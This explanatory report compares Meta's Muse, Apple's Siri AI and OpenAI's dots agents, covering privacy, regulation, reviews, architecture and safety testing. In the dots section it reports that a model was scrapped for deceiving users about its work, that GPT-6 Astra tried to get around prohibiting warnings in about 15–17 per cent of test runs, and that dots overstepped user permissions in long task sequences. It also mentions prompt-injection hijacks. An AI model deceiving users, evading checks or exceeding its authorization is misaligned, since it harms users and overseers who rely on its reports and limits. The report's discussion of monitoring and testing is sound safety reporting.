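Someone who installs Muse, connects a mailbox and never opens the settings has agreed by default to let Meta use their conversations for training. Those conversations can be revealing even if the emails themselves stay on the cloud computer. For example, a user who asks for help with a difficult email to a sister has told Muse about their quarrel.

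Meta calls that computer private, and it is private from other users, but the main model runs elsewhere. Sheasha says the computer sends out "limited data" when the model needs it and when Meta collects technical information about how the system is running. So the text of a request, and whatever Muse has to read to answer it, routinely leaves the computer.

Muse has no advertisements. Meta's promise about its ad systems is clear, but it covers only what Muse passes to those systems. A shop that receives an order from Muse still learns what the user bought, as it would with any other order, and Meta's promise does not bind the shop.

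Users can disconnect a service at any time and can ask Muse to forget a particular fact. In its launch announcement, Meta did not explain how to erase the whole computer or how long that would take, whereas Cursor gives Grok Bot users a deadline for deletion.

### Whether people should trust Meta with it

Most early objections were about Meta itself. Social Media Today pointed out that Muse requires people to put even more personal information into a tool Meta owns, and expected this to be a major point of contention. The timing was also bad, because in August Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026).

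Reece, a software developer and blogger, was more hopeful. Meta plans to earn money from Muse mainly by taking a small fee from transactions, and Reece thought this could avoid some of the harm of advertising, which rewards a company for keeping people on their screens. But Reece also called the plan potentially dangerous, because privacy matters even more in a product like this.

Meta's main answer is a future version called Muse Confidential VM, which it promised for the end of 2026. Only the user will hold the key that encrypts the computer and the conversations, so even Meta won't be able to read them. WIRED saw a draft of the technical paper and reported that Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, was working on it with Meta. Selected security firms will be able to inspect the source code regularly. Meta also plans to publish the finished software and a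 log so users can check that they are connecting to the version the firms inspected.

If this works as planned, it will be a much better answer than a promise, because outsiders can test it. The model is likely to be the difficult part, because text sent to it needs the same protection as the files that stay on the computer. Otherwise, Meta could still read the most sensitive material. People who signed up in September also had to decide whether to connect their mailboxes before any of this existed.

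Encryption would do little to protect people who never signed up for Muse. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending dinner invitations. The friends may not know that Meta's agent has a note of their allergies or religion, and the host controls the settings for that note.

### British regulators on launch day

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), raised this problem with Meta, among other issues. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said the regulator had been clear with Meta before the launch about Meta's duties under data protection law. Both users and "the wider public" had to be able to "meaningfully understand and control how their personal data is used". Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of reporting to the regulator while the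 product develops.

Two other regulators published statements the same day. Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, called this a rare joint show of force. The regulators had written to ministers about personal agents eight days earlier, through the forum where they coordinate their work.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which also enforces consumer law, had already obtained some changes to Muse's terms of use during talks with Meta, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The authority did not give details of the new clauses, so it is hard to know what British users gained.

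The Financial Conduct Authority said that technology companies in general must work out whether their agents give financial advice, promote financial products or provide payment services, and must talk to regulators if they do. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reported that a company can't escape the rules by calling itself a technology provider. The rules could matter a good deal for an agent whose selling points include saving people money. Recommending a car loan might well count as a regulated service, unlike helping someone sell a car.

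None of the three tried to stop the launch or accused Meta of breaking the law. They were watching Muse closely partly because it came first. Clifton (2026), in *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, described it as the first AI agent from a Big Tech company to launch in the country. What the regulators accept from Meta may therefore set expectations for its competitors.

### A week with Muse, and some shorter tests

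Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology and AI editor, used Muse for a week before its British launch. The headline of her article describes it as useful but clumsy. *Minha semana usando o Muse*, the BBC's Portuguese version of the article (Kleinman, 2026), covers several tasks and their results.

**Organizing daily life.** Kleinman connected Muse to a personal email account, a personal calendar and a phone's text messages, but not to any BBC accounts. Muse helped organize Kleinman's life, but the connections were uncomfortable to make and the week included some embarrassing interactions. Muse could not access many apps, and the ones it could were among the most personal.

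**Booking a train.** Muse found tickets but could not buy them through the cheaper app that Kleinman normally uses. In the end, it told Kleinman to make the booking.

Kleinman asked Muse to buy shelves from Amazon, which blocks Meta's agent from its marketplace and cites data security. Muse did not seem to detect the block, and for an hour it kept reporting that it was waiting for the page to load.

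Muse asked for permission every time before doing, sending or publishing something. Kleinman found this reassuring and slightly irritating, and noted that users can change the settings to give Muse more freedom.

The hour Muse spent on the shelves is the most telling of these examples. Any shop can refuse an agent, and Meta can't do much about that on its own. But an assistant that can't tell a slow page from a blocked one wastes the time it was supposed to save. A person would have tried another shop after a few minutes. Giving Muse information about the block or making it give up sooner seems easier than changing Amazon's policy.

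Muse showed a different limit with train tickets. It did the research but left the last step to Kleinman, which is close to what Siegler had predicted about travel. Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's, Ocado and the Debenhams Group are all working with Meta, so British shoppers may have less left to do themselves at those stores.

The permission requests are harder to judge. Meta designed Muse to avoid asking about every small action, yet that is roughly what Kleinman experienced. Some of the requests may come from cautious settings for new users, who have not yet authorized anything. The danger Meta's executives described remains, because a user annoyed by too many requests may loosen the settings too far.

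American reviewers had been kinder in September. Bell (2026) tested Muse for a few days for the technology site Engadget and confirmed in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that there was very little to learn before using it. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) called it "pretty great" and reported really liking a Meta product for the first time in years. The praise carries some weight because Siegler had spent months mocking Meta's AI efforts. Siegler also asked whether Meta could keep people using it.

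The Lenny's Podcast newsletter ran a longer trial of Muse, covering setup, calendar management, personal goals, shopping in the browser and a morning newsletter for the family. In its headline, the newsletter credited Muse with getting the consumer experience right. ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), a machine-written summary, calls the trial successful but does not give results for each task.

Reviewers agree that Muse is easy to start using, but they give much less evidence about how often it finishes a job correctly. Kleinman's week with Muse is the best evidence of that because it includes failures, though it covers only one person in one country, before the public launch there. An American with accounts at shops that accept Muse might have had a smoother week.

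### Eleven million users and a nervous industry

On 21 October, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. That had taken only a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) reported that the figure had passed 11 million by 9 November.

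Muse's growth appears to have slowed, from about 230,000 new accounts a day in its first 43 days to about 50,000 a day in the next 19. Both totals are rounded down, so the true difference could be smaller, but new apps often grow more slowly once the initial publicity has passed.

The number of accounts is also a weak measure of use. 凤凰网 reported in November that Muse had more than 10 million downloads and that about a quarter of users open it every day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. That is a respectable number for a two-month-old product, and the closest thing so far to an answer to Siegler's question about whether the habit will last. It is also less than 0.1 per cent of the 3.64 billion people who use at least one of Meta's older apps on an average day. All of these figures come from Meta, which has not published how many tasks Muse completes.

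Muse influenced the industry more through its first three weeks than through these totals, most of which came later. It topped the free chart in Apple's American App Store, above ChatGPT. On 22 September the technology journalist Casey Newton asked in *Muse is having a moment* (2026) whether consumer agents were the future or a mirage. The prominent Apple blogger John Gruber, whom Reece quotes, thought Muse drew attention because it gave every user a complete, lasting computer in the cloud and was easy to install and use. He considered the cloud computer groundbreaking.

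The claim about the technology is weak. Polat (2026), a product designer, argues in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* that nothing in Muse was fundamentally new and that anyone willing to tinker could have done the same six months earlier. He credits Muse's design, its marketing and Meta's advertising income, which let the company give the product away. Reece adds that ChatGPT Work already gave its users a cloud computer of the same size, but that hardly anybody knew. OpenAI had released the feature under the name "Work", although many of the tasks people want an agent for are unrelated to work.

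That comparison explains why people in the industry thought Muse had sped up the race. OpenAI had the better-known chatbot and had hired OpenClaw's creator, but Meta reached ordinary users first. OpenAI released dots on 29 September, exactly three weeks after Muse. That is too short a time to build such a product, and Reece notes that OpenAI had shipped the pieces months before. Muse's success could have affected when OpenAI combined them and how it presented them, but the dates alone don't prove it.

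## Apple's new Siri

Apple released its rebuilt Siri, which it calls Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, six days after Muse came out. It came as a beta in iOS 27, that year's main iPhone software update, and in the matching updates for Apple's other devices. Siri AI works on the user's own device and sends harder requests to servers that Apple designed to keep no data afterwards. Unlike Grok Bot and Muse, it doesn't give the user a cloud computer.

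Apple had first demonstrated much of this in June 2024 and then used it to sell the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it admitted the features would be late, and that December it settled a $250 million class action by buyers of the phone, according to The Keyword. Meanwhile, a team under the Apple executive Mike Rockwell rebuilt Siri around a large language model.

### New abilities, and who can use them

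The new Siri can find the name of a restaurant that a friend mentioned in a message, which the old one could not. Apple (2026) also gave the example of retrieving a hotel confirmation number from an old email. Siri can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, search the web and take follow-up questions. It can edit a set of photos and share them, or draft an email in the style the user normally uses with the recipient, such as short bullet points for a manager. A new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices.

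The new Siri requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or newer. Most iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later also qualify, as do recent Apple Watches if a supported iPhone is nearby. iOS 27 itself runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, so many people who installed the update still had the old Siri. Even owners of a supported phone had to join a waiting list, according to iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27, but there’s a catch*.

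At first Siri AI worked only in English. Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. It announced more languages on October 26. Siri AI did not launch in China, where Apple was still working through regulatory requirements. In the European Union it launched only on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, because Apple and the European Commission disagreed about how much access rival assistants should get to the iPhone.

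A large share of the iPhones that have Siri don't meet the requirements for the new version. PhoneArena wrote that Siri AI "ships by default to well over a billion iPhones", but that figure applies to Siri in general.

Apple does not sell a separate subscription for the new Siri. Some of Apple's AI features, including image generation, have daily limits, and most paid iCloud+ storage plans raise those limits, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026).

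### From a request to an action

Suppose a friend texts a user about a potluck dinner on Saturday. With the message open, the user asks Siri to put the dinner in the calendar, find the salad recipe their sister emailed and save it in Notes. Apple has named the parts of the system that would handle this but has not said exactly what order they run in.

The request goes first to the system orchestrator, which coordinates the searches, actions and models. Siri uses what Apple calls onscreen awareness to read the open message and work out what "the dinner" means and when it is.

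To find the recipe, Siri searches the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the user's messages, emails, photos and other content that the device builds and stores. The index covers other companies' apps only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, so Siri would not find a recipe in an unconnected app.

To act, Siri depends on App Intents, Apple's system for letting apps offer actions to the rest of the phone. A developer defines each action in advance, with its name and the information it needs. A calendar's "create event" action, for example, might take a title, a date and a place. The model chooses an action and fills in those fields, and the app carries it out. Apple's architecture also includes an "App Toolbox", which presumably holds the actions available on the device.

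An App Intent is more like a connector than computer use. Siri does not have to recognize a button on a screenshot, so a redesigned app is less likely to cause errors. But Siri can use only the actions developers have provided. If a calendar app has no action for inviting guests, Siri cannot invite them by navigating the app's menus.

Search and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. The model may not, because a phone can run only a fairly small one. Apple built five models for the new system:

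| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General language tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most tasks too large for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks with several tools |

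Apple designed AFM 3 Core Advanced to keep tasks on the phone. The model has 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and would normally need all of them in working memory. Apple instead keeps them in the phone's much larger storage. A small part of the model selects the sections that suit the prompt and loads only those, so between one and four billion parameters are active at a time. Loading from storage is too slow to repeat for every word, so the model changes its selection only periodically.

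Model routing means sending each task to a larger or smaller model depending on its difficulty. Apple has not said how Siri's routing works. The potluck request might run on the phone, while planning a whole menu around the guests' allergies might require a server. When a request goes to a server, the index stays on the phone, but the messages and emails that the server model needs to read must be sent with the request.

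### Google's part in it

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026). The agreement is not exclusive. The companies did not disclose the price, which earlier reports had put at about $1 billion.

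The statement made it sound as if the new Siri would be Gemini under another name, but Apple's executives denied this in June. In an interview covered by MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that no Gemini client code runs on the iPhone and that Siri AI contains no part of Google Assistant. Siri also does not use Google Search or the servers on which Google runs models for its own customers.

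Google contributed mainly while Apple was building the models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models. By this account, Apple used Gemini to help train its models, and Gemini does not answer Siri's users. Apple also trained the models on cloud TPUs, which are chips that Google designs. It is still unclear how much of the finished models derives from Gemini. "Based on" suggests more than "refined with", and Apple's own phrase, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", could mean either.

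Siri requests that run on the device or on Apple's own servers do not pass through Google's machines. Requests for AFM 3 Cloud Pro do run on Google's machines, but they arrive encrypted, and the server decrypts them only inside a protected part of the machine that Google's staff should not be able to read. Google can presumably tell how many of its machines Apple is using and how much encrypted traffic reaches them, but it should not be able to tell what anybody asked, what Siri answered or which emails Siri read to answer. In January, Google confirmed that it would work under Apple's rules and receive no Apple user data, AppleInsider reported. Apple does not train its models on users' personal data or their conversations with Siri.

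The requests most like an agent's work, which use several tools and a good deal of reasoning, are therefore the most likely to run in a Google data center. Their privacy depends on how well Apple's protections work on another company's hardware.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's name for those protections is Private Cloud Compute. It introduced the system in 2024 on servers with its own chips and extended it to Google's data centres in June 2026. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its engineers commit to the same five properties in both places:

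- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself enforces the limits, so they do not rest on a company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** nobody has a special way into a running server, even to repair it.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system much more widely.
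- **Verifiable transparency:** outsiders can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

The first check is automatic. In a process called attestation, the server gives the device a hardware-signed statement of which software it is running. If Apple has not approved that software, the device does not send its request.

Apple publishes the finished programs that run on the servers, along with tools for researchers to study them. It also gives researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws. For Google's data centres, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the hardware in use, so that nobody can secretly add a machine that has been tampered with. Where a compromised component could leak user data, at least two independent vendors have to vouch for the software, so Google could not approve a doctored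 server on its own.

This protection is much stronger than an ordinary privacy policy and covers the model as well as the stored files. Meta promised similar protection for Muse by the end of 2026, but Apple had it in place when the new Siri came out.

Users must still take some of this on trust. Finished programs are harder to inspect than source code, and very few users could inspect either. NVIDIA, Intel and Google all supply security hardware for the new servers, and an outsider cannot easily rule out a flaw inside a chip. Apple also wrote in June that the Google version would gain its full protections gradually over the summer. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple promised an updated security guide for later in the year, but neither company had disclosed which of Google's regions were involved. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer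 forum, asked how users could find out where a particular request had been processed. That is a reasonable question, especially for a hospital or a bank.

Sullivan (2026) pointed out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Private Cloud Compute servers can keep that data from Apple and Google, but they cannot prevent Siri from making mistakes with it, such as texting an address to the wrong friend.

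### What Siri leaves to its user

Siri is a personal agent only in a narrow sense, because the user has to ask each time. Viticci (2026), the editor of the Apple news site MacStories, argued in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* after a month of testing that the first version could not be considered an agent and would disappoint anyone who wanted long-running tasks or deep research. Apple calls its largest model "agentic", but it means that the model can use several tools to answer a request, not that Siri can work on a job overnight.

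Siri also does not start tasks on its own. An Apple Watch may suggest continuing a recent conversation, but this is only a reminder. People who want something to happen every morning can build an automation in Shortcuts, a separate Apple app that can also call Apple's models. They have to choose the trigger and the main steps in advance, whereas a Muse user could just ask for a daily briefing.

Siri is also limited in what it can do on websites. It can read a page that is open on the screen. In Apple's example, a sports fan asks it to find a team's home games and add them to the calendar, which Siri does through an app action. Apple has not described any way for Siri to click through a website and fill in its forms, as Grok Bot and Muse do. Siri could read the measurements of the alcove shelves from the shop's page, but the user would have to order the shelves unless the shop's app offered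 a suitable action.

Much therefore depends on other developers. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's release statement, which said people could already use the new Siri to text a friend in WhatsApp and play a book on Audible. The old Siri could also text through WhatsApp. Apple said the new Siri would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, search the note-taking app Notability and add a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy.

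Apple's June announcement does not list which actions need approval, which makes it harder to compare Siri with Grok Bot on approvals. Approval matters less when the user has just asked for the action and is holding the phone, but it still matters for actions that are difficult to undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. Siri can already help split a restaurant bill through Apple Cash.

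### What testers asked it to do

The technology writer David Pogue ran the largest test, trying 125 requests in the week of the release. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reported the results, and its headline implies that at least four in five requests worked. Reviews of personal agents rarely include such counts, but Pogue chose the requests himself. People who ask for one thing at a time find out immediately if it fails, so a similar failure rate would be much more serious in an agent that works through twenty steps unattended.

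In Viticci's July tests, Siri could set several timers from one command, and its new voices were very good at reading and summarizing notifications. By September, Viticci was using it instead of ChatGPT for small questions, such as looking up an actor's age during a film or the meaning of a word, according to *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026). For anything harder, Viticci still preferred ChatGPT and found Apple's models well behind. Siri eventually won Viticci over because it could do things in the iPhone's own apps that no other company's agent could, even though the actions were simple and the results sometimes imperfect.

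Apple's own graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the previous year's server model on 64.7 per cent of text prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 per cent. That is a big improvement, but over a weak predecessor, and Apple did not include any rival's model in the comparison. PhoneArena judged Siri AI still not as good as Gemini, which already had access to personal information on Google's and Samsung's phones. Its testers also ran into a bug that cut Siri off in the middle of a prompt.

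Some users lost features that had worked before. In *Siri is broken* (davep, 2026), a programmer describes using Siri mostly to set timers and reminders on an Apple Watch. These had been almost instant because the watch processed speech itself. After the update, they took about 20 seconds at best and more often failed, sometimes with a message that the main device was not available. This is one person's experience ten days after the release, but the new Siri needs an iPhone near the watch, which adds a connection that can fail. Few people will accept slower timers in return for better email search.

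Reviews were favourable but not excited. The Wall Street Journal's hands-on review said that Siri had finally grown up (summarized in MacDailyNews' *WSJ*, 2026). Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026) called it "practical but plain". TechCrunch tried the public beta in August and found that Apple had delivered on its promises "and then some" (republished as Ammon News' *Apple finally fixed Siri. So why does it feel anticlimactic?*, 2026). The assistant understood personal context, held a natural conversation and found information on the phone. But a working assistant no longer felt like a breakthrough, because other companies' agents were by then writing software and completing tasks with many steps.

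### Safer, or just late?

Apple has argued on safety grounds for limiting what AI assistants can do on their own, in a dispute with European regulators about its competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) warns against letting any AI system read messages, make purchases and act in every app without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". It notes that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to alter files. Apple has a commercial interest in this argument, since it would keep rivals out of the iPhone, but the risk is real.

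Siri's design does reduce this risk. Unlike Grok Bot, Siri doesn't keep a browser full of saved logins running on a server overnight. An assistant limited to the actions that apps publish could not have cancelled a stranger's place at the gym, as the Australian man's OpenClaw did, unless the gym's app had offered that action. And because users are normally looking at the phone, they are more likely to notice a mistake before Siri makes another.

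Siri is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads emails, messages and web pages that other people wrote. Its narrow set of actions limits what an attacker could gain, but those actions include sending messages, which is enough to leak private information.

The other explanation is that Apple is behind. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) observed in June that Apple was delivering what it had promised two years earlier, while its rivals had moved on to agents. Tom's Guide's *Apple spent years fixing Siri* argued that ChatGPT had made the new Siri irrelevant by changing what people expect. The history supports at least part of this explanation. Apple wanted to ship these features well before OpenClaw existed but could not get them ready, so it cannot have originally kept them modest because of the dangers of autonomous agents.

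Viticci interprets the same facts more charitably, arguing that Apple usually starts with a simple product for everyone and adds power later, while AI companies start with demanding users and simplify later. On that view, Siri could become more proactive in time, and Apple already has some of the parts, including a server model meant for using tools. But each step toward a more proactive Siri would weaken the case that it is safe. If Siri worked in the background or operated websites, it would need the approvals, records and protection against hostile text that SpaceXAI and Meta already have to build.

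## OpenAI's dots

OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February 2026, more than seven months before it released dots. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), a blog post about the move, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". It also quotes Steinberger, who wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would take a much broader change, more work on safety, and access to the latest models and research. Altman expected the work to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

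OpenAI kept OpenClaw separate from its own products. Altman said the program would live in a foundation as an open-source project that OpenAI would continue to support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, and Steinberger said the company had strongly committed to letting him keep spending time on it, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. OpenClaw also continued to work with models from any company, including OpenAI's competitors.

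Steinberger may well have had a large part in dots, but the February statements don't support calling them "Steinberger-led." They describe a job covering personal agents in general, and they were made months before dots had a public name. The resemblance between dots and OpenClaw isn't much evidence either, since Muse also resembles OpenClaw, and Meta built Muse while Steinberger was working for OpenAI.

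### What OpenAI already had

OpenAI had been selling some form of agent since 2025. ChatGPT agent, released that year, combined an earlier tool that could operate websites with one that did long research, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. It worked on its own virtual computer and asked permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it or take over its browser. ChatGPT Work, the desktop agent with connected apps, followed in July 2026.

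Dots kept the computer, the connected apps and the requests for permission, and added continuity. A dot can take responsibility for something that has no obvious end, such as watching for flats to rent, and keep working on it between conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report with an appendix on dots, acknowledges that neither persistence nor teams of agents were new. Dots did introduce a time budget, a setting that guides how long a dot works, which OpenAI combines with the older setting for how much the model reasons. In its tests of time budgets, OpenAI gave the model a deadline, a clock it could check and a way to wait.

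At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September and called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The day before the launch, OpenAI had scrapped that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had deceived users about its work. Altman and other executives told reporters that dots would use the older model, which the company considers much better aligned.

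### A refund on a television

To set up a dot, the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks after the user bought the same model. The dot notices, checks whether the shop matches its own lower prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

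To do this, the dot needs information about the purchase, perhaps from a receipt in the user's mailbox. It can reach the mailbox through a plugin, OpenAI's name for a connector. More than 4,000 apps were available this way at launch, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). The dot can then look up the current price and the shop's policy in the browser on its cloud computer. It often passes parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents it starts. The user can open the cloud computer at any time to see what the dot is doing, and can also let it work directly on a laptop.

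Then the dot reports what it has found and asks whether to go ahead. If the refund form is behind a login, the dot can sign in with a password saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, again with approval. OpenAI added this on 2 December, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news report on the changes.

How well this works depends partly on the retailer. Amazon blocks Muse, and if a retailer blocked dots too, the user would have to fill in the form. The dot would still have noticed the price drop, which most people never get round to checking for.

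### Starting work unasked

When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". Its connections are read-only during this research, so it cannot send messages or change anything.

This is an improvement on OpenClaw's heartbeat, which leaves the agent all its usual tools. If a dot misreads an email while looking around, it can distract its user with a bad suggestion, but it can't reply to the email. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for some work. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

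A misleading clue could still lead a dot to propose the wrong thing, or to act on the clue later. OpenAI tested this with notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, to see whether dots would check the evidence and do only what the user had authorized. It found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. With that sample size, the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 2 per cent, and OpenAI generated the tasks itself. The result is still encouraging, because a proactive agent receives clues like these all day.

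A proactive agent also needs a way to reach the user. At launch, people could message or call their dot in ChatGPT, or use it in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The dot keeps its context across these apps, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to colleagues in Slack without explaining it again.

On 28 October OpenAI began a beta that let Pro users in the United States text their dots through iMessage on iPhones or RCS, its counterpart on Android phones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot can exchange texts only with its owner. Neither the dot nor OpenAI can read the owner's other conversations. Another company, Linq, sends and receives the texts, so anyone who uses the feature is also trusting Linq with some of the dot's information. By December users could also reach their dot from Apple CarPlay, but texting was still limited to some Pro subscribers.

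### The check before an action

Several things can stop a dot from acting. Users can set their own preferences, which OpenAI calls Custom Rules. OpenAI has also written a confirmation policy specifically for dots that sets out when they must ask. In auto-review, a separate model examines actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. If auto-review rejects an action, it blocks the action and tells the dot not to try anything substantially similar. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

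Auto-review came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and works much like the Grok Bot feature of almost the same name. OpenAI gave the reviewing model extra instructions for dots, then tested it on records from dots its employees had used. The testers edited these records so that an action the employee had allowed was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the words that gave permission. They made 30 cases for each of six kinds of problem, including spending money and deleting data. OpenAI reports that the reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorized.

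That weakness matters for a personal agent because people often give vague instructions. Someone who tells a dot to "sort out dinner with Anna" may or may not want it to write to Anna, and both the dot and the reviewing model have to infer which. OpenAI deliberately used difficult cases, so the results don't show how often the reviewer would miss something in ordinary use.

OpenAI's other tests suggest why it needs a separate check. When a warning prohibited an action, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the warning in 17.2 per cent of test runs with a four-minute budget and 15.4 per cent with a four-hour budget. In another test, it never completed an action that auto-review had prohibited. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results fit the lesson from OpenClaw that an instruction alone doesn't reliably stop an agent.

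Users can also weaken the controls by telling a dot to stop asking for approval. OpenAI's testers tried this while posing as attackers, and at first found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated those problems in the scenarios the testers retried, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. This suggests that an instruction alone can't switch off every request for approval, although OpenAI was still working on known weaknesses when it released dots.

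### When a job outlasts its permission

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can keep working for weeks, so its user may give it permission for one job and then forget, or change their mind halfway through.

OpenAI tested the second case by changing something partway through a task, such as withdrawing a permission. The dots responded properly in 45 of 49 attempts, including all 17 in which permissions changed explicitly. In the four failures, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was still allowed to do.

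The test of forgotten permissions was harder. A dot received an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all on the same persistent computer. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the current limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6 per cent of the runs with five tasks in between, and 19.7 per cent of those with ten, for going beyond what the user had authorized.

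None of these violations was severe. Typical ones were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, or editing a shared document without being asked. OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to them. That is probably right for most document edits, but a user might mind very much if a dot that had read their medical letters for one task mentioned an illness in an email for another, even if nothing else went wrong.

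The trend is more worrying than either figure because OpenAI sells dots as agents that take on more and more of a person's work, and a dot running since October will have done far more than ten tasks. The test can't show whether the rate keeps rising, levels off or depends on how similar the tasks are. Letting the model reason more is a partial remedy, since it improved the results in the longer version. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to repeat important limits when starting a new job instead of assuming the dot will infer them.

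OpenAI gives each dot its own computer, whereas all of a user's Grok Bots share one. The separation should stop a problem with one dot from reaching another's files and logins. But many people won't have a second dot. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Enterprise members and people with a Standard seat on the Business plan can each create only one personal dot. Separate computers don't protect someone who uses the same dot to handle bank statements and answer strangers' emails.

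### Memory and training

A new dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user. That memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The dot then learns from feedback how the user likes things done.

This gives OpenAI an advantage over its competitors. A new Muse user has to tell the agent about their family, job and plans, or connect the accounts that contain this information. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT for three years may have told it most of this already. However, they shared it with a chatbot that could only reply to them, and it is now available to an agent that can write to other people. It would therefore be worth reviewing the saved memories before creating a dot. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and delete individual memories or whole conversations.

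A setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may train its models on this material. If it is on, OpenAI may use what people share with ChatGPT, including their chats and saved memories. Users can turn it off at any time, and OpenAI does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers by default, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. These are ChatGPT's general rules, but they matter more with a dot because an agent collects a lot that its user never typed, much of it written by other people.

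### Who could have one, and when

On 29 September OpenAI began gradually releasing dots, at first to subscribers aged 18 or over on its expensive ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro came in several versions, including Pro 200 at $200 a month and the new Pro 500 at $500. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. Everyone needed a desktop computer to create a dot, either in the app or on the web.

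| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Dots open to Pro and Business Premium; Enterprise customers get a beta, off by default; use does not count towards plan allowances for a month |
| 28 October | Texting begins in beta for Pro users in the United States |
| 18 November | Dots become available by default to Enterprise workspaces, unless an administrator opts out |
| 2 December | Dots open to ChatGPT Plus worldwide and to Business Standard; people in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK can use them across the eligible plans |
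| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI plans to start charging Enterprise customers for dots |

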